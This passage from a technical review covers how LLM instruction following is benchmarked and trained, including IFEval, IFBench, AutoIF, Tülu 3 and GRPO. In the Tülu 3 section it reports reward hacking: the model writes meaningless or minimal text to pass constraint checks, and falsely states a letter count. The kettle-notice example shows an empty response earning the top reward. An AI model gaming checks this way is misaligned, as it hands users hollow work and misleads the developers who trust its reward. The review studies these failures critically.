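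To build the set, one language model planned a conversation in which an assistant was likely to fail, a second played the user, and a third, drawn at random from six leading models, played the assistant. People then edited the results, which took 74 minutes per conversation, compared with 154 minutes to write one from scratch.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 41.4% on average across the four categories, o1-preview 37.2% and GPT-4o 12.5%. The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it, which by itself holds the six models' average to around 50% or less. The differences between models are more informative. Claude led on instruction retention, with 58.6% against 34.3% for o1-preview, while o1-preview led on versioned editing, with 39.0% against 24.4%. Scores showed no visible trend as the number of turns grew, so the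 difficulty is probably in working out which earlier message matters.

Newer models do better on conversations. On AdvancedIF's multi-turn prompts, which are also deliberately difficult, GPT-5 met every criterion 73.9% of the time. The 41.4% and 73.9% scores come from tests with different conversations, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of progress. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) combines several turns with several constraints per turn. Programs check one part of the test, and an LLM judge checks the other. It includes only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once, which guards against failures caused by impossible instructions.

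### Inverse IFEval: instructions that go against habit

Supervised fine-tuning examples usually show tidy, correct and well-formatted answers, so a model may score well on ordinary constraints partly because they match what it would do anyway. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, that require the opposite. Its eight types include code without comments, text with intentional flaws, deliberately wrong answers, and advice with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks.

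In September 2025 the best English scores were 75.7 out of 100 for OpenAI's o3 at high effort, 74.7 for o3-mini and 73.7 for GPT-5 at high effort. Scores differed much more within a single type of instruction. On instructions to give deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 93.9, GPT-4.1 scored 30.8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.0 on writing code without comments, so it did not struggle with all unusual instructions. Training that rewards correct answers may make instructions to give wrong ones especially hard for a model to follow.

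The paper compares its questions to an IQ test, which measures something useful with problems that people rarely face in daily life. This argument fits the questions that ask for deliberately wrong answers, but it isn't needed for requests such as prose without bullet points, which many users make.

### Reasoning and constraint following

Work on MathIF, a 2025 test that adds constraints to mathematical problems, found that training a model for mathematical reasoning can weaken its ability to follow constraints. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) used IFEval and an English translation of ComplexBench to examine the related pitfalls of having a model reason before it answers.

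Later comparisons mostly favor reasoning. AdvancedIF tested four models with minimal and with full thinking. Full thinking raised every model's average task pass rate, for example from 75.5% to 77.9% for GPT-5 and from 60.9% to 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Inverse IFEval, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 in English, compared with 40.3 for the version without thinking. But on the type of instruction that Inverse IFEval labels "question correction", the thinking version scored only 5.9, compared with 34.8 for the other.

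These results don't contradict the MathIF finding, which is about the effect of training, because they mostly compare different amounts of thinking before an answer. Mathematical training could weaken constraint following while extra thinking makes up for some of the loss. The two Qwen3 versions differ in training, but not only in mathematics. A direct test would compare one model before and after mathematical training on the same constraints. Developers rarely release both versions of a leading model, so it is still unknown whether the finding holds for the models of 2026. Any loss in Gemini 3.1 Pro was small enough that it still included nearly all of the several thousand words required in Arize's test. Beyond 5,000 words, it failed in a new way, using its whole output budget on reasoning and writing little or no report.

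### How well the judges agreed with people

Each test that relies on a judge compared some of its verdicts with human ones.

| Test | Compared with people on | Simpler judging method | Final method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 100 responses, pass or fail | 67% (one score out of 10) | 88% |
| InFoBench | single questions from 50 instructions | – | 89% |
| ComplexBench | single questions from 200 instructions | 75% (one score out of 10) | 88% |
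| MultiChallenge | six models' replies, pass or fail | 37% (judge reads the whole conversation) | 94% |
| Inverse IFEval | two responses per question | 88% (before tuning) | 98% |

Asking separate questions worked better than asking for a single score in every comparison researchers made. For FollowBench, the human experts agreed with each other only 85% of the time, so a judge that matched their majority verdict 88% of the time was about as consistent with it as the measure could show. For InFoBench, GPT-4 was more accurate than paid crowd workers, who reached 84%, and it cost $19.40, compared with $187.50 for the crowd workers and $1,416 for the experts.

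Wen and colleagues made checking more accurate by giving part of it back to programs. For example, to check a 100-word limit on a summary inside a longer response, a language model copies out the summary and a program counts its words. On questions of this kind, agreement with people rose from 82% to 95%. Copying out the relevant text is also more precise than IFEval's loose check, which deletes the first or last line regardless of what it contains.

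About 23% of the six models' replies passed in MultiChallenge, so a judge that failed every reply would agree with people about 77% of the time. The final method beat this baseline with 94% agreement. The simpler method fell below it with 37%, which suggests that the judge accepted most of the bad replies. To fix this, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had a person write one question per conversation that the judge can answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contains nuts. The judge then doesn't have to notice the nut allergy itself. But a question this narrow can also pass a useless reply, such as one with no recipes.

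For Inverse IFEval, the researchers chose the best judge model for each type of instruction, then adjusted its prompt and added graded examples. If they tuned the judge on the same responses they used to measure its accuracy, 98% is too high an estimate for new responses.

An error rate of 12% per question matters less for ranking models than for grading one response, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of questions. If a response is graded on eight questions, a judge that is right 88% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting all eight verdicts right, assuming its errors are independent. In reinforcement learning, those eight verdicts determine the reward for that response.

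## 2024: using constraints to write and select training data

In 2024 developers began using checking programs to build training sets. They added constraints to ordinary prompts, sampled several responses to each, and kept the ones that passed, a method called rejection sampling.

### Append, sample and filter

For *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) drew prompts at random from a public SFT dataset and added up to five constraints to each. They kept a list of conflicting constraints so that no prompt received an impossible combination. Five models then answered the prompts, and programs checked every constraint. The best model, Qwen-72B, met all the constraints in 26% of its responses, and the worst, Llama3-8B, in 6%. If every prompt were equally hard, a developer would need about 4 samples from Qwen-72B, or 17 from Llama3-8B, for each response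 that passes. The researchers paired responses that met every constraint with responses that missed at least one, and used the pairs for DPO in a controlled comparison with GRPO.

*SmolLM2* (2025), which introduced a small open model, discarded even more. It used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write 550,000 instructions with constraints like IFEval's, along with responses. It removed incorrect responses and instructions with conflicting constraints, which left 56,300 pairs, about a tenth. It then deleted the pairs that shared a run of ten words with IFEval, more than a third of those left, and kept 36,000.

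### Nemotron-4 and IFEval's templates

NVIDIA used the recipe for Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, and took the constraints from IFEval itself. Models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). An open model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote prompts such as "Write an essay about machine learning." NVIDIA chose some of these at random and added to each an instruction made from one of IFEval's templates, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs." In some conversations the instruction applied to all later questions, and in others the user asked the model to revise its previous answer to fit the instruction.

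To make preference pairs, NVIDIA had several intermediate models answer each prompt, checked the answers with a Python program, and paired a response that passed with one that failed.

| Stage of training | IFEval task pass rate, strict |
|---|---|
| SFT on code | 46.4% |
| SFT on general data | 61.4% |
| DPO | 61.7% |
| Reward-aware preference optimization, round 1 | 78.2% |
| Round 2 | 79.9% |
| Round 3 | 79.9% |

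DPO added almost nothing to the IFEval score. NVIDIA noticed that the model's probability for both responses in a pair kept falling during DPO, even when the better one was good. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two. NVIDIA added an SFT term on the better response as a partial remedy, then moved to reward-aware preference optimization, which trains the model to match a reward model's estimate of how much better one response is than the other. The first round of this training raised the score by 16.5 points.

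The constraint prompts were one of many components at every stage, so the table doesn't show how much they contributed. The final score of 79.9% was slightly above the 77.1% that NVIDIA lists for a version of GPT-4. But Nemotron-4 had trained on the same 25 types of instruction that the test contains, so its score is good evidence that it learned those types but weak evidence about any others.

### AutoIF: a model writes the instructions and the checks

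People had written IFEval's templates and checking programs by hand, which limited how many types of constraint a developer could train on. In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to do this work. Their method, AutoIF, starts from a small set of handwritten instructions with one constraint each. The model is prompted to write new, similar instructions and to avoid requests that code can't easily check, such as a metaphor in every sentence.

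For each instruction, the model then writes several checking functions and test cases. Each test case is a sample response labeled as one that should pass or fail. Any of these can be wrong, so AutoIF uses the functions and test cases to filter each other. It discards code that won't run, test cases whose labels disagree with at least half of the functions, and functions that get at least half of the test cases wrong.

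Function 1 in the table below comes from Dong and colleagues, who publish it with one of their instructions, "Keep your response under twenty words without sacrificing clarity." The other two functions and the test cases are invented to show how the filter works.

| Test case | Label | Function 1: at most 20 words | Function 2: under 20 words | Function 3: under 20 characters | Functions that agree with the label |
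|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's play a game of chess." | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 3 |
| A 12-word sentence | pass | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 3 |
| A 30-word sentence | fail | fail | fail | fail | 3 of 3 |
| A 10-word sentence with the wrong label | fail | pass | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |
| **Test cases the function gets right** | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | |

AutoIF drops the mislabeled sentence and function 3. It keeps function 1, which is slightly wrong because "under twenty" excludes a response of exactly 20 words. Only a test case of that length would reveal the error.

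AutoIF then checks each surviving function by back-translation. The model reads the function without the instruction and writes down what the code requires, which here might be "Answer in at most 20 words." A small classifier compares this description with the original instruction, and AutoIF discards the instruction if the two contradict each other, which happened in about 15% of cases. A function that required at least 20 words would fail this check. The example function doesn't check for clarity, but this omission isn't a contradiction, so AutoIF keeps the instruction.

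AutoIF then joins the instruction to 16 real user queries from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and samples eight responses to each. One query was "Let's play a game shall we?" The printed response has 18 words, asks which game the user has in mind, and passes both remaining functions. A response must pass more than half of the functions, so one of exactly 20 words would not qualify because it passes only function 1.

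Finally, the model rates how well each response answers the query, and AutoIF removes those that score below 8 out of 10. This filters out mismatches, such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit. The remaining responses become SFT examples. Each preference pair combines a response that passed most of the functions with one that failed them all, such as a 40-word reply about the game.

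The filters still let some bad functions through. Another printed instruction asks for a five-line verse with a strict AABBA rhyme, but the model's function checks only the last character of each line and requires the pattern AAABB. A verse whose lines end in "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course" doesn't rhyme AABBA, but it passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. Requiring functions and test cases to agree gives limited protection, because the same model writes both and can make the same mistake in each.

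### What AutoIF achieved

Dong and colleagues trained small models on data from larger ones, and large models on data they had generated themselves. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by either of two forms of DPO. Offline DPO uses preference pairs the team collected while building the data set. In online DPO, the model being trained writes new responses, and the checking functions sort them into pairs, so the pairs reflect its current mistakes.

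| Model | Source of the data | Training | IFEval task pass rate, loose | FollowBench criterion pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | – | none | 43.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | SFT | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | SFT, offline DPO | 44.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | SFT, online DPO | 46.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | SFT | 52.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | SFT, offline DPO | 59.3% | 54.4% |
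| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | SFT, online DPO | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | – | none | 80.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | itself | online DPO | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | – | none | 83.8% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | itself | online DPO | 85.6% | 66.5% |

The FollowBench gains are more interesting because that test includes constraints on content and style that AutoIF's programs never check. The two large models improved more on FollowBench than on IFEval, so training on checkable constraints apparently helped them with other constraints too. For the small model with GPT-4's data, the IFEval score rose by 15.9 points and the FollowBench score by only 3.4, and offline DPO raised the IFEval score while slightly lowering the FollowBench score. How much the training helps with other constraints seems to depend on the model and the data.

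The quality of the model that wrote the data mattered more than the training method. Removing all the quality filters lowered the small model's IFEval score by 2.2 points, whereas replacing Qwen2-72B with GPT-4 as the source added 8 to 15 points. GPT-4 was also the best at programming of the models tested, which fits a method that relies on generated code. Alibaba, where the researchers worked, used AutoIF in training its released Qwen2-Instruct models.

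Dong and colleagues also checked the training data for test prompts by searching for runs of 13 tokens shared with the test and having a chatbot look for rephrased prompts. The overlap in wording with IFEval was between 2.9% and 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for ShareGPT, and the chatbot found at most two rephrased prompts in any set. This makes it unlikely that the models memorized test prompts, but they could still have been trained on the same types of constraint, since a word limit with a new number and a new query shares little text with the original. AutoIF's printed examples include word limits and a banned letter, and IFEval tests word limits and letter counts.

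### Working backwards from a good response

Rejection sampling wastes many examples. With Qwen2-72B as the source, AutoIF reduced 123,000 candidate examples to 10,000 for SFT and 4,000 preference pairs. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this waste by starting with an existing prompt and a good response, then writing down constraints that the response already satisfies.

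Kettle notice A, for example, has 51 words and three bullet points, and opens with an apology. If the original prompt was only "write a notice about a leaking kettle", the method could add "use between 40 and 60 words", "include three bullet points" and "begin by apologizing". The notice already meets all three constraints, so nobody has to write a new one.

Qi and colleagues took prompts and responses from four public data sets. Llama3-70B-Instruct generated constraints on style, content and structure, then checked each one against the response. Python scripts produced six types of constraint that models handle badly, including length, keywords and forbidden punctuation. For a length constraint, the script counted the words in the response and chose a random range around that count. The researchers then added constraints, usually six to eight, to each prompt in random order. The resulting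 data set, CRAB, has 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints each.

They trained models to write the response from the prompt and constraints, and also to write the constraints from the prompt and response. Leaving out this reverse training lowered Mistral 7B's average IFEval score from 54.5% to 52.1%.

The main comparison is with Conifer, a data set for which GPT-4 wrote the constraints first and then the responses. After SFT, Mistral 7B averaged 54.5% on IFEval with CRAB and 53.9% with Conifer. On FollowBench, its task pass rate was 43.3% with CRAB and 44.9% with Conifer. Neither order clearly produced better constraint following. CRAB was probably much cheaper to build, since it reuses existing responses and needs only an open model that can recognize constraints. Recognizing constraints is easier than satisfying seven at once.

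The reverse method may also preserve the quality of the writing. Qi and colleagues had Llama3-70B-Instruct answer 100 instructions with and without their constraints. GPT-4o more often gave the answers written without constraints top marks for fluency, coherence, clarity and interest. After further training on general preference data, the CRAB model beat the Conifer model in a length-adjusted 60.6% of direct comparisons on ordinary requests.

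The main weakness of writing constraints to describe existing responses is that the constraints lack diversity. People seldom answer in the style of Shakespeare unless asked, so ordinary responses contain few unusual styles to describe. The CRAB model did much worse than the Conifer model on FollowBench's style constraints. A developer who writes the constraint first can ask for any style, and the two methods would probably work well together.

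Working backwards reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 examples by hand and found little noise. But in the example they print, an answer about solving a Rubik's cube begins with "One easy" and is paired with the constraint that every word must have at least 15 characters. The script may have used the length of the longest word instead of the shortest. The answer also lists 13 moves for a solution it describes as having 10, and the model that wrote the constraints repeated the mistake by requiring 10 moves or fewer. A faulty description in the reverse method creates a constraint that the response never met, much as a faulty check in the forward method can let through a response that breaks its constraint.

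### Whether a smaller, better set is enough

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared five ways of choosing the best 10% of a general instruction data set for training. Their own method favors examples that make related instructions easier for the model to answer when included in its prompt. An LLM judge preferred the responses of models trained on the selected examples to those of models trained on the full data. But on IFEval, models trained on the full data scored highest in all four combinations of model and data set.

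| Model and data set | All the data | Best of the five 10% selections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53% | 52.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9% | 48.5% |

Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on broad coverage than on the quality of each example. A plausible reason is that a 10% subset contains fewer kinds of constraint than the full data. The IFEval comparison doesn't include a random 10% subset, so it can't show whether the five selection methods were better than choosing examples at random. None of the methods selected examples by whether the response followed its instruction.

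AutoIF did select for this, and stricter filtering helped up to a point. When Dong and colleagues required an instruction's functions and test cases to pass a larger share of the checks, the data shrank and the trained model improved. The best threshold for responses was passing 80% of the functions, and requiring all of them made the model worse. The two results are compatible if it helps to discard responses that break their instructions but hurts to discard sound examples that only look less useful. RubricHub, a later data set, filters responses by rubric score, which extends the approach to criteria that a program can't check.

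### Prompts on which every response fails

Rejection sampling produces nothing from a prompt if every sampled response fails. With eight samples per prompt, this happens to about 9% of prompts if each response has a 26% chance of passing, and to about 61% if the chance is 6%. The lost prompts are mostly the hardest ones, so the data set contains too many constraints that the model could already meet. Preference data loses the same prompts, because each pair needs a response that passed.

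Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in mathematics in *DART-Math*. In a widely used set of sampled solutions, 51.1% of the hardest problems had no correct solution. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the sampled solutions. The researchers kept sampling on hard problems until they had enough correct answers or reached a limit. Given more than 100 attempts per problem, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 90% of a set of test problems at least once. Models trained on the rebalanced data did better than those trained on ordinary rejection samples.

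Sampling more responses is riskier when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a model satisfies a difficult constraint once in 1,000 attempts, and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. About 91% of the accepted responses would then be false positives. The faulty rhyme checker shows how such responses could enter the training data, and their share grows as the constraint gets harder.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the failed responses instead, by removing the unmet constraints from the prompt so that each response satisfies those that remain. Kettle notice B threatens the customer, but it is a good answer to a prompt containing only the word limit, the three bullet points and the deadline. During reinforcement learning, B scores 0 under the original prompt and 1 under the shortened one, and the policy learns from the contrast which constraint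 made the difference.

This method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.6% to 81.0%. SFT on GPT-5's responses to the same data raised it to 75.6%, and reinforcement learning with the fractional reward raised it to 77.3%. On ComplexBench, replaying failures raised the score from 49.1% to 53.3%, while SFT lowered it to 47.3%. Replay can't supply a successful example for a constraint that the policy never meets. The policy has to generate one itself, perhaps after it has learned to meet the other constraints more reliably.

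## Late 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning with checking programs

Most developers who used checking programs in 2024 used them to choose training examples. AutoIF's online DPO came closer to reinforcement learning because it checked responses from the model being trained, but it used the results only to sort those responses into preference pairs. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues used results from checking programs directly as rewards to train Tülu 3.

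### How Tülu 3 turned checks into rewards

The reward v is 10 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. Lambert and colleagues settled on 10 after pilot experiments. Training maximizes the average of

v − β × KL

where KL measures how far the policy has departed from the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. A response that reaches the length limit without ending gets −10, which teaches the policy to finish its answers.

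The researchers made 14,973 training prompts by adding constraints from IFEval's 25 types to requests from an existing SFT data set. They mixed these with an equal number of math problems and trained with proximal policy optimization rather than GRPO.

The gains on IFEval were small. The model with 8 billion parameters went from following 81.1% of prompts to 82.4%, or about seven more prompts out of 541. The model with 70 billion went from 82.6% to 83.2%, or about three more. Some runs of the 8-billion model reached 84.8% but did worse on other tests, which lowered their overall average. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, constraint prompts helped so little in early runs that the researchers dropped them and rewarded only mathematics.

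Lowering β weakens the KL penalty and shows what the reward encourages. At 0.01, the model wrote meaningless text to satisfy the checks. At 0.1, its answers mostly made sense, but some did only the minimum. When a prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs with dividers, the model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, without giving a length. Another prompt asked for the letter "e" to appear 14 times. The model gave a length of about 15 centimeters and added that "the letter 'e' appears 14 times", but the letter appears 15 times in the answer.

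### Early evidence of overfitting to IFEval

Lambert and colleagues wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), with 52 constraint types not in IFEval. They did not look at its scores while developing their models.

| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6% | 26.1% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 83.2% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0% | 34.5% |

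The gap could mean that models had learned IFEval's constraints specifically, or that the new constraints were harder. A comparison of training data favors the first explanation. Tülu 3's SFT data included synthetic prompts written for invented users, and the instruction-following prompts among them used IFEval's constraint types. When the researchers removed all the synthetic prompts, including those for mathematics and code, the 8B model's IFEval score after SFT fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. Its score on IFEval-OOD, which tests other constraint types, barely changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%.

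### IFBench: 58 constraints and 300 prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, later built IFBench. They collected ideas for constraints from language model users, wrote others to cover basic skills, and kept those that a Python function could easily check. IFBench has 58 constraint types, including all six examples that Lambert and colleagues print for IFEval-OOD.

| Group | Example |
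|---|---|
| Count | use every standard punctuation mark at least once, including the interrobang (?!) |
| Ratio | write two statements for every question |
| Words | use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Sentence | make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the one before |
| Format | end every sentence with an emoji |
| Custom | list the start dates of all Napoleon's battles, written as YYYY-MM-DD |
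| Copy | repeat the request with its first word changed, and do not answer it |

Each of the 300 prompts contains one or two constraints. The custom prompts are complete requests. For the rest, the researchers added constraints to real users' requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used only requests held back from WildChat's public release, so a model is unlikely to have seen either the request or the constraint during training. People checked that each constraint fit its request, since a constraint about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. Scoring follows IFEval, with a strict check and a loose one.

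The test also has a multi-turn version. The user makes a request without the constraint, gets an answer, and then asks the model to rewrite the answer to satisfy the constraint.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, whereas models with as few as 2 billion parameters had passed 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraint types. They probably do, but the gap in scores overstates the overfitting, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Using only words of prime length would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model trained on neither. The experiment with Tülu 3's training data is better evidence of overfitting, because it changes what the model is trained on while the tests stay the same.

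### The 29 training constraints

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraint types, IFTrain. These cover skills that models lacked, such as copying text from the prompt, counting and formatting. They combined the 29 with IFEval's 25 and attached them to requests from Tülu 3's SFT data, which gave between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts for most experiments. They used a list of conflicting constraints to avoid pairings such as IFTrain's "no word should be repeated" with an IFEval constraint to use a word at least twice.

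The paper describes the training types as separate from those in IFBench, but some are close relatives.

| IFTrain | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in a given sentence, at a given position | the same constraint |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
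| Copy the text between two character positions | copy the text between two word positions |

IFBench therefore measures transfer to both similar and unfamiliar constraints. Training on IFTrain covers parts of IFBench, but training on IFEval's own templates covers far more of IFEval.

### The summed reward on three constraints

For a prompt with several constraints, the reward is

R = Σ vₖ × mₖ × wₖ

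where vₖ is the result of the check on constraint k, and mₖ and wₖ are a multiplier and a weight. If vₖ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is the number of constraints the response satisfies.

Suppose the prompt asks for a notice about a leaking kettle and adds three constraints from IFTrain: use no exclamation marks, start with the word "Important", and write two paragraphs separated by three asterisks. The policy writes four responses:

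- E consists of the word "Important", the three asterisks and the word "Kettle".
- F is a clear notice with the right opening and layout, but it says "We are sorry!"
- G is a clear notice that starts with "Important", but it has one paragraph and an exclamation mark.
- H is a clear notice that starts with "Dear customer" and has one paragraph and an exclamation mark.

| Response | No exclamation mark | First word | Two paragraphs | Reward | GRPO advantage |
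|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.34 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.45 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

This sum isn't divided by the total weight, as the weighted average for rubrics is, so a prompt with six constraints can receive twice the reward of one with three. Under GRPO, the sum and the fractional reward give identical advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

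E comes first even though it tells the customer nothing, because no part of the reward depends on the notice being a notice.

### Results on familiar and new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues trained several models with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The table compares Tülu 3 8B after DPO with the same model after GRPO training, and with Qwen2.5 7B trained directly from its base version, which had only learned to continue text.

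| Test or group | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | The same, after GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B base, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, overall | 81.1% | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| IFEval, length | 68.6% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| IFEval, keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5% | 44.6% | 53.7% |
| IFBench, count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| IFBench, words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
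| IFBench, sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% | 71.1% |

These gains are much larger than the one point that reinforcement learning added to Tülu 3's IFEval score. The method differed from Tülu 3's in several ways, including more constraint types, several constraints per prompt, GRPO, and no mathematics in the training mixture. Tülu 3's small gain is therefore weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning with checking programs can achieve.

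A 19-point rise on IFBench is good evidence that training on some constraints helps models follow others. *VerIF* (2025), which combines programs with an LLM judge, provides further evidence. Its training data covers length, keyword, format, content and style constraints, and the trained model also improved on most of the other constraint types in IFEval.

### What helped the training generalize

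Pyatkin and colleagues' first controlled experiment varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. Models trained on up to five or six constraints did better than models trained on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. One possible reason is that prompts with more constraints produce more distinct reward levels, which makes a tie across all 16 responses in a group less likely. Ties are common with one constraint, because the responses often all pass or all fail, and a tied group gives the policy no training signal.

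A second experiment kept all 29 IFTrain constraint types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 types from IFEval. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score. IFBench scores depended less on the number of IFEval types, although the researchers report that a larger and more varied set of constraints generally helped on IFBench too.

Many constraints contain a number, so a model could also learn to follow a type of constraint only for the numbers it practised. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the training numbers. For a limit on sentences, for example, the test used values from 1 to 20. One model trained on limits from 20 to 40, another on the same range as the test, and a third on a wider range that included it. The model trained on a different range from the test consistently scored lowest on IFEval. The model trained on the wider range did as well as the one trained on the test's range,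 and often better. Training on a type of constraint evidently doesn't teach a model to follow it for every value. Widening the range takes little effort because the checking program stays the same.

Finally, the researchers left out one group of IFEval constraints at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Removing letter case or format constraints made almost no difference, and the model still scored 89.65%. The starting model already passed 94.2% of format constraints and 82.9% of case constraints, compared with 68.6% of length constraints, so it had less to learn about format and case. The small effect is therefore only weak evidence that skill on other constraints transferred to them.

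### Base models, reasoning and conversations

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues also started from base models, which they prompted to reason before answering.

| Starting model | IFEval after training | IFBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 88.2% | 54.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO, which builds on Llama 3.1 | 92.2% | 44.6% |
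| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 87.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 89.1% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2, base | 70.4% | 46.6% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 74.5% | 44.6% |

In all three families, the base model ended slightly lower on IFEval but higher on IFBench, by 8 to 10 points for Llama and Qwen. The researchers attribute the better generalization to reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that reasons can count words or draft a sentence before answering. But the experiment doesn't isolate reasoning, because the base models also had up to 10,240 tokens per response during training, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. A fair test would train the same starting model with and without reasoning.

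A high IFBench score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful for other tasks. The trained Qwen2.5 base model scored 53.7% on IFBench, but 15.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. It had learned to satisfy constraints but lacked the rest of the training that makes a model useful.

The multi-turn experiments compared training on single requests, on conversations, and on both. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B:

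| Training data | IFEval types, single turn | IFBench, single turn | IFEval types, multi-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 89.1% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| Multi-turn | 81.5% | 34.7% | 90.2% | 68.6% |
| Both | 86.6% | 54.8% | 89.5% | 72.9% |

The paper reports that training on conversations mostly improves the multi-turn version of IFBench. But for this model, it improved only the familiar IFEval types, and the IFBench score fell by 3 points. The mixture had the highest IFBench score in both settings, which made it the best choice for new constraints. All three models also did far better on IFBench when they could rewrite an existing answer than when they had to answer and satisfy the constraint at the same time. This is probably partly because a model that rewrites an answer already has the content.

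### GRPO against DPO on the same prompts

Checking programs can produce preference pairs as well as rewards. To compare the two, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same two starting models on the same prompts, once with GRPO and once with DPO on the 31,751 pairs they built by rejection sampling.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | none | 72.8% | 20.7% |
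| | DPO | 76.89% | 25.2% |
| | GRPO | 85.77% | 28.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT and DPO | none | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| | DPO | 79.67% | 29.3% |
| | GRPO | 89.65% | 30.6% |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, with a lead of 9 to 10 points on IFEval. The second round of DPO may not have improved the IFEval score, but the comparison is uncertain because the starting score of 81.1% may come from the loose check and the other scores from the strict one.

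On IFBench, GRPO's lead over DPO was only 3.4 points from the first starting model and 1.3 from the second. With 300 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the second difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment strongly supports GRPO for constraints in the training set but leaves open how much GRPO helps with new ones. The final GRPO-trained Tülu model reached 44.6% on IFBench, but the researchers report no comparably trained DPO model.

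The preference pairs were part of DPO's problem. The five models that wrote the responses mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% answered prompts with one constraint and only 2% answered prompts with five, so DPO had few good examples of the hardest task. With GRPO and the summed reward, a policy can learn from the difference between a response that meets two of five constraints and one that meets three, even before it meets all five.

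GRPO also had the advantage of training on the policy's own mistakes, while DPO used responses from other models. In AutoIF's experiments, DPO usually did better with the policy's own responses than with a fixed set of pairs. Some of GRPO's lead may therefore come from using fresh responses and giving partial credit, which a version of DPO could also do.

### When the constraint displaces the task

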